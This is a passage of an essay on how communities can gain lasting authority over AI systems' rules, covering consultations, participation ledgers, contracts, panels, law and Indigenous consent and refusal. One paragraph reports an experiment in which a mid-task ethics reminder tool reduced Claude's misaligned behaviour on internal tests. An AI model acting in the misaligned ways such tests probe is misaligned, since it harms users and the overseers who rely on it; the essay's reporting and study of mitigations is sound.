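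This was real influence, and disabled people had some reason to welcome it. But Anthropic chose which principle to take, and participants had no say in how long it would last. When the company replaced its list of principles in January 2026, this one was no longer a separate rule. The new document includes fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the many values Claude should weigh. Anthropic may have thought that these covered disability, or that a capable model no longer needed the reminder. It does not appear to have explained what happened to the principle, so a disability organisation that had welcomed it in 2024 would have had to compare the two texts to notice the change.

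Anthropic asked outsiders from various fields and traditions to comment on the values in its 2026 constitution, according to the company's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. It then expanded these exchanges into a series of dialogues, starting with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

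The first dialogues were about moral formation, meaning how a person, or perhaps an AI model, develops good character. Religious communities have thought about this for centuries, so Anthropic had good reason to ask them. It also said it did not want to align Claude with any single tradition. The company hopes the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviour it tests, but it has not promised they will.

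One session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, led to an experiment. The group discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

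Anthropic gave no figures in the announcement and was still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder rather than the pause. It could test this by comparing the tool with one that returned a neutral sentence of the same length. If both worked equally well, the pause would be the more likely explanation. The improvement would still be useful, but less of it would be due to the scholars' idea of an external conscience.

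Anthropic's dialogues are open to the charge of ethics-washing, which means conspicuously discussing ethics to look responsible while avoiding limits on what a company can do. The company chose the participants, did not name the groups in the announcement, and kept all the decisions. It can also mention the dialogues whenever someone asks whose values Claude has. But the experiment counts against the charge, because staff built and tested something based on an idea from a conversation, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had wanted only good publicity.

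But the tool helps Claude act on commitments Anthropic has already chosen. The scholars improved a technique but, as far as the announcement shows, did not change any of those commitments. Birhane and colleagues would probably class this as participation that improves a technical component, the least demanding of their three kinds. Better evidence against ethics-washing would be a change to the constitution that one of the groups asked for and Anthropic at first resisted.

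The dialogues also give the groups' members little representation. Anthropic can learn a great deal from a theologian about what a tradition teaches on honesty, but she may have no authority to accept a sentence about her religion on behalf of the people who practise it. To say that her community approves, Anthropic needs to ask whoever can speak for that community.

### How far the case for the final say goes

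OpenAI begins its account of the 2025 exercise by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it kept the final decision. These positions are compatible if there are good reasons for someone at the company to have the final say. Developers can offer several reasons, some of which justify much more discretion than others.

Safety is the strongest argument for letting the developer decide. A developer can see patterns of misuse across millions of conversations, while a participant sees one request at a time. The developer may also have evidence about weapons or cyberattacks that it cannot safely publish. These are good reasons to let it reject a proposal that would create a serious danger, even if most people support the proposal. But they have little bearing on whether a chatbot should call someone "Deaf" or "hearing impaired". If the developer thinks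 the association's wording could put a child at risk, it should be able to describe the risk, at least to a reviewer who has agreed to keep the details confidential.

Liability also supports a veto, but a narrow one. Courts and regulators will hold the developer responsible for its product, and they are unlikely to pursue a Deaf association that suggested a sentence. A developer should not have to adopt a rule that its lawyers have good reason to think unlawful. OpenAI's Spec, however, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Almost any unpopular sentence might harm a company's reputation, so if reputation is a sufficient reason for a veto, the developer can reject whatever its customers dislike. For example, a hospital chain that sells implants might dislike an answer that presents signing as a reasonable choice, but that would be a commercial problem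 for the developer, not a legal one.

OpenAI wants the rules in its Spec to be consistent with one another, and it says that nobody can keep all the behaviour, training and consequences in mind at once. If 50 communities each wrote a sentence without seeing the others', some of the sentences would conflict, and an editor would have to find the conflicts and propose solutions. But the editor can send a sentence back with a note about the conflict so that the community can revise it. The need for consistency therefore doesn't justify discarding a sentence without asking the community that wrote it. The text can also be changed, as OpenAI updated it four times between September 2025 and August 2026.

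Members of the public who took part in the 2025 exercise also wanted incompatible things, and OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone. Someone has to choose, but it need not always be the developer, particularly as it has a commercial interest in the answer. The developer has a better claim to decide when the conflict affects everyone who uses the model, because no community can speak for all of them. Its claim is weaker when a community and outsiders disagree over how to describe that community.

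A serious objection to moving even these decisions away from the developer is that the association answers to its members, while the chatbot also advises hearing parents who cannot vote in the association's elections. Parents misled by an answer can complain to the developer or sue it, but they may have no way to hold the association accountable. If the developer handed over the wording entirely, it would give power over these parents to a body they did not choose. This is a good reason to include parents on a joint panel and to keep medical facts outside the association's control, but it does little to justify leaving the whole matter to the developer, which the parents did not choose either.

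### What a duty to give reasons would require

These arguments would justify a developer in keeping a veto over dangerous, unlawful or inconsistent rules, but not in using it without explanation. A duty to give reasons would leave the final decision with the developer but require it to explain each rejection to the people who made the proposal. OpenAI has shown this is feasible by publishing its reasons for rejecting tailored political content and postponing erotica.

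To give a useful reason, a developer would state the ground for its decision, the evidence behind it, and what would change its mind. "We need more research" would not be enough. OpenAI could have said, for example, that it would reconsider erotica once it could keep children out with a stated level of reliability. Participants could then have judged whether the standard was reasonable and, a year later, whether OpenAI had met it. A developer should also give reasons when it removes a principle it adopted from the public, as Anthropic could have done with the one on disability rights.

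Publishing the reasons for these decisions should take a manageable amount of work. OpenAI's researchers had already condensed a thousand people's views into a limited number of proposals before the internal review began, and the reviewers must have had some reasons for their decisions. Writing these down takes time and may be embarrassing, especially if the real reason was that a large customer would object. That embarrassment is useful, because a developer that expects to publish its reasons is less likely to rely on bad ones.

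A developer can still give a poor reason and refuse to change its decision. It might tell the association that its medical advisers prefer the original sentence, then train the model on that sentence. The association could publish a reply, and journalists or regulators might take an interest. To get the decision reversed, the association would need an agreement that lets someone other than the developer review it.

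## Giving communities authority that lasts after the consultation

Even if the association wins such a review and the developer adopts its sentence about signing, later revisions of the specification could remove or change it. Anthropic's disability principle lasted less than two years as a separate rule. Developers also replace their models, and a new model may interpret the same sentence differently or follow it less often. If each release had a 10 per cent chance of breaking the promised behaviour and nobody repaired it, the chance that it still worked after eight releases would be about 43 per cent.

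Quite possibly nobody would notice, because by then the delegates have gone home and the staff they worked with may have changed jobs. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* reports that its organisers had difficulty showing participants the outcome of their work, even though they had tried to keep people involved for a long time.

### The Participation Ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a remedy called the Participation Ledger, a set of linked, machine-readable records meant mainly for public-sector AI. It has five parts.

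For each contribution, the *evidence record* lists the contributor's role, what they consented to, what they were paid, how long others may keep the material and how others may use it. A community could, for example, let a developer use its prompts to test a model but not to train one. Contributors can use pseudonyms.

Anyone who changes a dataset, a policy or a model must cite the contributions that prompted the change. These citations, called *influence links*, show what staff say they changed and why, but they don't prove that the contributions caused the change. Each record also includes a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can detect later tampering.

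Each change comes with a test that specifies the input, the expected behaviour and how to measure it, using human raters if necessary. Staff rerun the test on every new version. Software engineers do the same to catch regressions, which are faults that appear when an update breaks something that used to work.

A *capability voucher* lets an authorised steward, such as a community organisation, ask for one of the system's functions to be paused or set conditions for its use. Vouchers apply only within an "adoption boundary", the deployments controlled by an organisation that has agreed to honour them. A city could switch off an image generator in its own consultations but could not stop the vendor from selling the same generator elsewhere.

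*Participation credits* record that a contribution is still useful, such as when a test residents wrote catches a regression. A credit has no value until the organisation agrees to pay for it.

### One rule in the ledger

Suppose a hospital network offers parents an app built on the developer's model, and its contract adopts the ledger with the Deaf association as steward. The entry for the association's rule might look like this:

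| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Contribution | The sentence about signed languages, by eight elected delegates at $300 each per meeting. The developer may publish it and train on it, but the transcripts stay with the association |
| Change | The new sentence in the specification, 200 training examples and a weight of 0.5, all linked to the contribution |
| Test | 50 parents' questions. Three Deaf adults and an audiologist score the answers, and at least 45 must be medically accurate and present signing as a real option |
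| Evaluation runs | Version 1 passes with 47 good answers. Version 2 fails with 39 |
| Voucher | The association pauses the app's answers about childhood deafness, and the app refers parents to hospital staff until a corrected version passes |
| Credit | The hospital pays the association an agreed fee for catching the regression |

A fall from 47 to 39 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a score of 44 would be harder to interpret. If version 1 gives good answers 94 per cent of the time, an equally good successor would still score below 45 in about 8 per cent of tests. Over ten such releases, at least one false alarm would be more likely than not. When a version narrowly fails, the association should therefore repeat the test with new questions before it pauses anything, since a pause also takes information away from parents. It should also keep some questions secret, because a developer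 could train the model on 50 known questions without improving its answers to any others.

### What the four projects had recorded

Mushkani based the design on public documents from four urban projects. In the first, which produced the Mid-Space and LIVS datasets, community groups in Montréal wrote prompts and judged generated pictures of public spaces. EVADIA+ turns what residents say in consultations into indicators for planners. AI-EDI-Space and Street Review used residents' ratings of photographs to train models that assess public spaces and streets. In WeDesign+, 29 workshop participants wrote 440 prompts for pictures of possible urban designs.

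Three of the four projects explained how they recruited people. All four only partly described participants' roles and consent, and only WeDesign+ stated its payment terms. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes. A resident who had judged pictures of a public square could learn that researchers had trained a model on the judgements, but not whether her complaint about the benches had made any difference.

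A project may do things that its documents don't mention. Mushkani found no payment terms in the documents for LIVS or Street Review, but *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's later doctoral thesis (2026), reports that participants in the research were compensated. Mushkani also worked on at least three of the four projects. Mushkani deserves credit for reporting their gaps, but such closely related projects are a narrow basis for a general standard.

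The ledger has barely been tested. Mushkani wrote a formal template and checked that sample entries fitted it, but did not deploy the ledger anywhere. Interviews are planned with eight to 15 procurement staff, community stewards and engineers about whether the ledger is workable. Nobody yet knows how many hours the records would take to maintain, or whether a hospital would honour a voucher if the pause were expensive.

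### What records leave out

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that better records will help much. The paper analyses 22 documents about three American cases: a tool for screening families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; a police surveillance programme in Detroit; and Oakland's surveillance technology law. It describes a "legibility trap", arguing that institutions record the input that fits their categories, such as attendance and coded feedback, and filter out whatever would limit them most, especially demands not to deploy a system at all. Detroit fully documented its participation process, but the process changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organised for years against the city's facial recognition, described herself as "beyond exhausted".

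Pandey and Saxena chose their cases for contrast, so the cases are not evidence of how common the trap is. But the ledger seems vulnerable to it. If a member of the association objected to hospitals using chatbots in place of interpreters, the ledger would count her objection as a contribution, but there would be no resulting change to link it to, and no test of the chatbot's answers would measure it. Mushkani concedes that organisations might concentrate on filling in fields. The ledger could also require an entry for every rejected proposal, so that an auditor could at least see the neglect.

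### Participation between the general model and its uses

Another approach is to give communities authority over something smaller than a general model. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to involve the public in general models and concluded that these attempts run into a "participatory ceiling", the term Lupetti and colleagues later borrowed. Companies have little incentive to share control, and a model meant for every purpose makes poor use of local knowledge. A teacher, for example, can say a good deal about a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but her experience is less help in deciding whether a general model should value respect above clarity.

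Suresh and colleagues therefore add two layers above the general "foundation" model. The "subfloor" serves one field, such as health care or journalism. Charities, unions or local governments own its shared data, tests, rules and perhaps an adapted model. The "surface" is a particular use, such as one clinic's transcription tool, and the people it affects help decide whether to have it at all.

In their clinical example, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt a speech-to-text model, and choose which risks auditors should check. Each clinic can then build on this work. In the same way, Deaf associations, parents' groups and audiologists could maintain one set of tests for questions about deafness, and each hospital could add questions from its own patients.

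This example and the other two, on journalism and fraud detection, are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each field with an expert. LIVS provides some evidence on local adaptation. According to Mushkani's thesis, 30 community organisations helped to develop the dataset over two years, and the researchers used its 37,710 comparisons between pictures to adapt an image generator. Residents then made 2,100 further judgements, preferring the adapted model in 700, the original in 300 and neither in 1,100. They therefore chose the adapted model in 70 per cent of the cases where they had a preference, but they had none in more than half of all cases. The pictures were of public spaces, and advice to parents may be harder to improve.

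### Community Models

The communities that CIP worked with used something close to a surface layer. Under CIP's Community Models framework, a community's constitution guides the chatbot's answers without changing the underlying model's training. The code is published, and any group can use it.

CIP describes three deployments in detail. One involved the people returning from prison. In another, a group of Sri Lankan journalists wanted explanations of technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. In the third, Nigerian digital influencers wanted an assistant that would warn them about privacy and misinformation and suggest local solutions before outside ones. All three groups finished their constitutions and launched their chatbots, which shows that people without technical training can do this work. CIP reports no measurements of how well the chatbots followed the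 constitutions.

Members then made little use of the chatbots, so CIP concluded that shared rules are more useful where individuals cannot choose their own settings. It suggests trying them next in a school district's tutoring system, a hospital's triage or a court's legal tools, but has no results from such uses. The hospital's app in the constructed case would also qualify.

### Tang's case against top-down alignment

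Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that no small group of researchers can decide what alignment means for everyone. Tang compares AI developers to the social media companies of the 2010s, whose central teams wrote global rules and missed local dangers, including the disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang prefers the approach of X's Community Notes, where volunteers add context to posts and a note appears only if people with differing views rate it helpful.

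Tang wants AI models to cite the clause of the specification behind an answer, users to be able to take their data to a competitor, and communities to have assistants tuned to their own histories and dialects. Tang would also have training reward answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. Like group-aware consensus, this would probably help large factions more than Deaf signers.

Tang's main evidence is Taiwan's response to fraudulent advertisements in 2024. The government sent 200,000 random text messages asking what to do, and 447 people who mirrored the population deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously supported new laws within months, and Tang reports that the advertisements had disappeared by 2025. Tang took part in these events and gives no figures for the decline. If the account is right, though, the deliberation helped to change national policy, which is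 far more than most consultations achieve.

The example is better evidence for public deliberation than for community assistants, because it involved no such assistant. The participants' conclusions became binding only when parliament turned them into law.

### Contracts and procurement

A contract with the developer is probably the association's quickest route, because nobody else has to agree. It would need to cover future models, or the promise could lapse when the developer retires the current one. It should also set a payment for each missed deadline, since a court might struggle to calculate damages for a bad answer about signing. The association would still need enough money to sue. Pandey and Saxena point to UTOPIA, an early Scandinavian participatory design project in which a trade union backed the workers' legal agreement. Few communities have an ally with such independent power.

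Customers have more leverage, because they can refuse to buy. Mushkani's thesis builds procurement terms around a "right to AI", an idea that *The Right to AI* (2025) had adapted from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city". As the thesis defines it, this right entitles communities to exercise institutional power over AI systems that materially shape their lives, including the authority to revise or shut them down. It goes well beyond a right to use AI or to have its decisions explained.

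A city that followed the proposal would write permitted and forbidden uses into its contracts, give independent auditors access, and set conditions for pausing or ending use. It would also have to reauthorise a system after a material change to its data, model or purpose. This requirement would help residents keep their influence, because a vendor could not quietly replace the model they had approved. A hospital network could adopt similar terms and include the association's test.

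A supplier breaches Mushkani's sample procurement clause for the ledger if it fails to deliver the records in the agreed format, but it could apparently deliver complete records of a failed test and still comply. The hospital would need to add that no version may answer parents' questions until it has passed the test.

### Seats on a panel or board

The thesis also proposes permanent panels of 12 to 18 people for cities. Most members would come from a demographically balanced sample, and a few seats would go to particular stakeholders. Members would be paid, meet every three months and record their disagreements. At one point Mushkani says a panel should be able to block a badly framed project, but elsewhere the panel only recommends a pause or closure, and a council committee authorises the most consequential systems. In Arnstein's terms, a panel that can only recommend is still placation,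 even if it meets regularly. Mushkani sketches how the plan could fit Montréal's public works but has not tried it there.

Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation to explore how a joint committee might divide its seats between developers and citizens. A population of 1,000 simulated citizens proposed rules to a committee of 50, and some of the citizens tried to get harmful rules adopted or to clog the process with false claims of disagreement. When at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors, the median share of adopted rules that were harmless depended heavily on who held the seats:

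| Developers' share of seats | Harmless rules |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |

The simulation assumed that developers never act in bad faith, so these figures are not a good argument for giving developers a large majority. An association worried about a developer's commercial interests can learn nothing about that risk from the simulation. The simulated population was also extremely hostile. With seats split equally, the process met the researchers' standard even when 55 per cent of citizens were trying to insert harmful rules, so the results are fairly encouraging for an equal panel.

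Even with no bad actors in the simulation, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, because the committee could handle only 20 in each round. A real panel would need enough staff to keep up, or the developer could delay a rule by leaving it in the queue.

A seat on the developer's board would let the association learn about decisions that a panel never sees. But in many countries directors must act in the company's interests, so a Deaf director could not simply vote as the association instructed. The other directors could also outvote her.

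### Law

Legislation can bind developers that never agreed to negotiate and, if a public body enforces it, protect communities that can't afford a lawsuit. Oakland's ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena count it among the strongest American laws of its kind and find that participation there partly escaped the legibility trap. But the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the law's organisers immediately recognised as a way around it. Other jurisdictions have moved to stop local governments from conducting such reviews.

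Laws also need majorities, which small groups struggle to win in national votes. The association would probably find more allies for a general rule than for a law about signed languages. The general rule could, for example, require developers that sell to hospitals to publish the results of patients' tests for every release. In the meantime, procurement seems the most promising route, because a hospital can make payment conditional on passing a test without waiting for parliament to act or relying on the developer's goodwill.

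### Safety limits and members' rights

Local authority could conflict with rules that protect everyone. Suresh and colleagues warn that tools for adapting models could also help people who want abusive ones. A community might also sincerely want its assistant to recommend a dangerous remedy. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" for Claude and says any other training or instruction should be consistent with it, so a community's rules for Claude would apply only where they fit the constitution.

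That arrangement is sound for weapons or dangerous medical advice, as long as the developer does not call rules unsafe merely because it dislikes them. An independent reviewer could decide whether a local rule crosses one of the limits.

A community can also use its authority against its own members. A religious school's assistant might refuse to tell a pupil about contraception, or the Deaf association's leaders might want the hospital's app to say as little as possible about cochlear implants. Being able to consult another chatbot is not much help to a child who does not know what the first one left out. Some protections therefore have to be outside the community's control, including access to accurate medical information and a way for individuals to complain to someone other than their leaders.

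When a disagreement does not threaten anyone's rights, Beltoft and colleagues would mark the rule as "contested" and print a minority version beside the main one, with equal standing. The same body would draft both so that the minority version is no worse written. Developers could then have the model present both positions, or use the minority version where it fits. The view of the signer who loves her implant would be in the text, where a later panel could adopt it.

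### What a local layer cannot reach

The most serious objection to local layers is that they do not change the general model. A hearing parent might get a good answer from the hospital's app and a worse one from an ordinary chatbot at home. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the biases of the model it is built on. They add that layers make it harder to say who is responsible for harm, much as an app store and an app's maker can each blame the other.

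They reply that groups can use a shared layer to put pressure on the developer together. In their journalism example, a single writer has little hope of changing how a company collects training data, but a union could negotiate for thousands of writers and offer licences to their work. Deaf associations in several countries could run the same test on every major model and publish the scores, and hospitals could buy only models that score well. A developer might still fix only the version it sells to hospitals, so the associations would have to put the same questions to the ordinary chatbot that parents use at home.

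## The standing to refuse

Tests, contracts and seats on a panel are useful only to a community that wants to take part. The First Nation with the winter stories might decide that no developer may record its elders and no chatbot should tell the stories in any season. The best legal basis for that refusal is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), meaning agreement a people gives through its own institutions, without pressure, with full information and before a decision is made. FPIC belongs to Indigenous peoples, so the Deaf association could not invoke it but could write similar terms into a contract.

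### What the four words require

FPIC appears in six articles of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (2007) adopted.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody may relocate a people without its consent |
| 11 | States must offer redress for cultural, intellectual, religious or spiritual property that others took without consent |
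| 19 | States must consult a people to obtain its consent before they adopt laws or administrative measures that may affect it |
| 28 | A people has a right to redress for land that others took, used or damaged without consent |
| 29 | States must prevent the storage of hazardous materials on a people's land without consent |
| 32 | States must consult a people to obtain its consent before they approve projects affecting its land or resources |

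Articles 11 and 31 come closest to covering the winter stories. Article 31 adds a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions, but does not mention consent. Article 19 applies to states, so a nation that objected to a sentence in a company's model specification would have to argue from it by analogy.

*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, explains each word. Consent is *free* if nobody coerces or manipulates the people, and if they choose their own representatives, help to design the consultation and can leave it. It is *prior* if talks begin while the project is still an idea and leave time for the people's own way of deciding. Most participation in AI would not be prior because, as Elmqvist and colleagues note, it tends to start after developers have settled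 the core design.

To be *informed*, a people needs accurate information, in a language it understands, about the project's purpose, scale, reversibility, and possible harms and benefits. *Consent* means explicit agreement to each relevant part of the project, with agreed times for review and renewal. A nation's agreement to one version of a model specification would therefore not cover the next.

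Only the people as a whole can give or withhold this consent. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), a statement to a UN meeting in July, objects to reducing consent to clicking a box or accepting digital terms that many people have not read or understood.

### Legal force and the dispute over a veto

The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself. But the Expert Mechanism argues that the Declaration creates no new rights and only applies existing ones, such as self-determination, to Indigenous peoples' circumstances. In practice, much depends on national law. The United States voted against the Declaration and later announced its support, but has not adopted it into domestic law, as *Speaking Authorship*, an article on copyright and Indigenous languages, points out.

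Canada passed a law in 2021 to implement the Declaration, and its Supreme Court held in 2024 that this law had made the Declaration part of the country's positive law, according to the law firm BLG (2026). Kebaowek First Nation then challenged the approval of a nuclear waste site in Ontario. Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) reports that the court quashed the regulator's decision but described FPIC as a "right to a robust process". In October 2026 an appeal court upheld the approval and ruled that the Declaration does not automatically prevail over inconsistent Canadian law, according to Mach's *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (2026). The First Nation has turned to the Supreme Court, according to First Peoples Law (2026). Also on that court's docket is a separate case about miners who could register claims online before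 anyone consulted the affected First Nations.

Governments have long worried that FPIC amounts to a veto. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, argued in a 2009 report, *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples*, that consultation must aim at agreement or consent, but that its principles do not imply a right of veto. A year later, according to the UN Special Rapporteur (2010), Peru's government quoted that remark to support amending a consultation law so that the government would have the final say whenever talks failed, even if a community had refused.

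The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples thinks that arguing over the word "veto" undermines free, prior and informed consent. It argues that the more a decision affects a people, the stronger the case for requiring their consent. A state that goes ahead without consent enters a "legal grey area" and must show that doing so is necessary and proportionate, and commercial gain is not a sufficient reason. This gives a people less than an absolute veto but far more than a right to be heard. It also fits Article 46 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which allows only limits that are strictly necessary, such as to protect other people's rights. A developer that accepted the same standard could override a people's refusal if that were necessary to keep its model from giving dangerous medical advice, but not merely because users enjoy winter stories.

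A contract can also give a community the right to refuse. In July 2026 British Columbia signed an agreement that requires Simpcw First Nation's consent for a copper mine, according to Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026). An AI developer could sign a similar agreement for a named set of rules or recordings.

### Refusal as a considered position

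The anthropologist Audra Simpson developed the idea of ethnographic refusal from research in her own Mohawk community, Kahnawà:ke, near Montréal. In a 2007 article, she described interviews about who belongs to the community, a painful subject because Canadian law had long interfered with membership. At certain points people stopped talking, although both she and they knew there was more to say. She also left some of what she knew out of her writing, because publishing it could weaken the community's claim to govern itself. In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), she connected these silences to Mohawks' rejection of Canadian and American citizenship. They were not asking either state for better treatment, because asking would concede its authority over them.

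"R-Words: Refusing Research" (2014), by Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, presents refusal as a criticism of social science. It argues that researchers tend to invite marginalised people to speak only about their pain, that universities do not deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be the help a community needs. Refusal can also redirect attention to the institution that is asking. The Deaf association, for example, could decline to give more accounts of childhood operations and suggest that the developer study why its raters liked the pitying answer.

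A community has reasons for a considered refusal, though it need not share them. The Expert Mechanism lists three: the proposal is against the people's interests, the process was faulty, or the people do not trust the institutions behind the proposal. A developer can repair a faulty process and ask again, but repeatedly inviting a nation that has rejected the proposal itself is a form of pressure.

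An unanswered email is harder to interpret than an explicit refusal, because the nation's office may be short of staff or the message may have gone to the wrong person. For peoples who live in voluntary isolation, however, the Expert Mechanism says that avoiding contact can itself express non-consent. It is safest to treat silence as a lack of consent without announcing that the community has refused.

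Opting out as an individual is different again. A woman who turns off a chatbot's training setting keeps her own conversations out of the next model, but the setting doesn't affect stories that other people upload. Her choice also isn't evidence of what her nation wants.

### Standing Rock and the Lakota Language Consortium

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe refused only after outsiders had spent years recording its elders. The dispute shows how little a late refusal can recover, though it was not about AI.

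Two non-Native men, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit that makes dictionaries and teaching materials. From 2005 Ullrich worked with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker born in 1933, and with other elders. *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024) reports that the tribe at first saw the work as a way to revive its language.

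The speakers signed releases, and the Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes one from July 2007 that gives the consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use" recordings in all current or future formats. According to the tribe's complaint, the agreement Taken Alive signed paid elders up to $50 an hour for what the consortium claims are exclusive rights. The consortium registered the copyright in its materials under its own name alone, so members of the tribe needed its permission to use them.

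After Taken Alive died, her grandson Ray, a Lakota teacher, asked Ullrich in August 2020 for the recordings of her. By his account, Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. Ray started making his own materials with elders and posted lessons on Facebook that his grandmother had taught him. He then received a copyright infringement notice.

In May 2022 the tribal council banned the consortium and its founders from the reservation. In its resolution, the council said it wanted to reclaim materials made there with elders' help, and it required future outside projects to pay speakers fairly. The consortium says it sent the tribe 12 recordings that October, with a free and irrevocable licence to use them. In March 2023 the consortium's leaders filed an ethics complaint against Ray Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, which put their teaching licences at risk. Nine tribes wrote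 in support of the couple, and a state board ruled in the couple's favour in June.

The council voted in October 2024 to sue for the recordings and any works derived from them. The tribe's suit, in its own court, alleges breach of contract and violations of a 2015 tribal code on cultural resources, which can include the Lakota language and oral history. In May 2026 the consortium asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the contract claims were too old and that the code did not apply to events that predated it. It also said the tribe's reading of the code would stop members from selling their own stories or art without the council's permission. *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, by the consortium's law firm, mctlaw, stresses that speakers took part voluntarily and were paid or offered payment.

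The consortium has a point about members' freedom. But under its preferred reading, the code would protect only works the tribe already owns, and an outsider could avoid it by signing up elders one at a time. The court could instead distinguish between a member selling her own work and an outside organisation acquiring rights to many speakers' recordings. The tribe's code is also not the only restriction on members. The obstacle for Ray Taken Alive, who is a member, was the consortium's copyright.

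The ban kept the consortium off the reservation but could not cancel its copyright or recall its dictionaries. *Speaking Authorship* proposes that Congress presume a tribe to be joint author of such materials. Standing Rock could then have used the recordings freely, but it could not have stopped the consortium from licensing them to an AI developer, because in American law one joint author can usually license a work non-exclusively without the other's agreement. A developer might claim that "all current or future formats" covers training, which no speaker could have had in mind in 2007. Te Hiku, the Māori media organisation, has avoided this problem by rejecting outside offers for its language data.

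### Four things a community can refuse

A developer can comply fully with a nation's refusal to take part by no longer asking, leaving the nation's name out of its publicity, and not substituting a few willing individuals or a simulation for it. The developer can still read what the nation has chosen to publish. Communities have good reason to stay away if taking part could count against them. In one case, the Supreme Court of Norway cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of its decision, although the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism warned that such rulings could discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part.

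A nation might instead talk to the developer but refuse to let anyone record certain knowledge. CARE's principle of authority to control supports this, and Miole and Park argue in an opinion piece published by the United Nations (2026) in September that some knowledge should not be digitised at all. The developer can stop recording and remove known copies of that knowledge from its training data, but it cannot find every copy. Outsiders may have published a story a century ago, and paraphrases may appear on thousands of websites. Those copies are often free to use, but Animikii's *Free and prior informed consent and Indigenous data* (2026) quotes the scholar Chris Andersen's warning that open data may not be great for everyone from an Indigenous perspective.

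When a community rejects a rule, the developer can drop it. If the developer keeps the rule for a reason such as safety, it can publish the community's objection beside the rule and avoid implying that the community approved. The community should not have to withdraw from the whole process for its objection to count.

A community that refuses deployment asks the most of a developer. In *Beyond the Façade*, van Geuns (2025) argues that AI governance needs "mechanisms of refusal", including public boards with veto power and communities that can halt a system that harms them. This is realistic for a single product, since a developer can decline to sell a tutoring app to the nation's school and a hospital can honour a capability voucher. It is harder for a general chatbot, because blocking it on the nation's land would also cut off members who want it, and nobody can recall a model once its weights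 are public. A small community is unlikely to stop a worldwide release, and it probably should not be able to do so alone unless the danger is grave, since many other people have a stake in the decision.

### Taking material back after training

Withdrawal is simple before training starts, because the developer can delete the elders' transcript and its copies. During training, each example slightly changes a very large number of the model's numerical weights, and no single weight contains the transcript, so deleting the file afterwards does not remove its influence.

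The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the transcript, but that may cost far more than a developer would spend on one community. A developer can more realistically promise to leave the material out of every later model. Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to suppress particular information. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested several by retraining the adjusted models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asking about the others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the information had remained in them. Newer methods may do better, but the nation should ask for a test like this before accepting unlearning as a remedy.

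By then the developer may also have used the transcript to produce a rule, test questions, scores for a reward model and practice conversations written by another model. An agreement should list which of these the developer will delete if the nation withdraws. Good records would help the developer find them. Animikii describes a prototype, built with the Cheyenne River Sioux, that uses a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter, to record a community's decisions about genomic research. Such a log can prove that consent has ended, but it cannot remove anything from a model.

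Regulators can force a developer to delete trained models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. But the commission had accused the company of deceiving its users, and the models were much smaller than those behind a general chatbot. A nation that had agreed to training and later changed its mind would have a weaker case.

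It is better to keep the material separable from the start. The developer could put the nation's text in a database that the chatbot searches, or use it to train a small add-on to the model, and delete either on request. The developer could also wait 90 days after the last meeting before training on anything, to give the elders time to reconsider. FPIC requires telling people whether a project is reversible, so the developer has to explain these limits before anyone tells a story.

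### Calls for consent throughout an AI system's life

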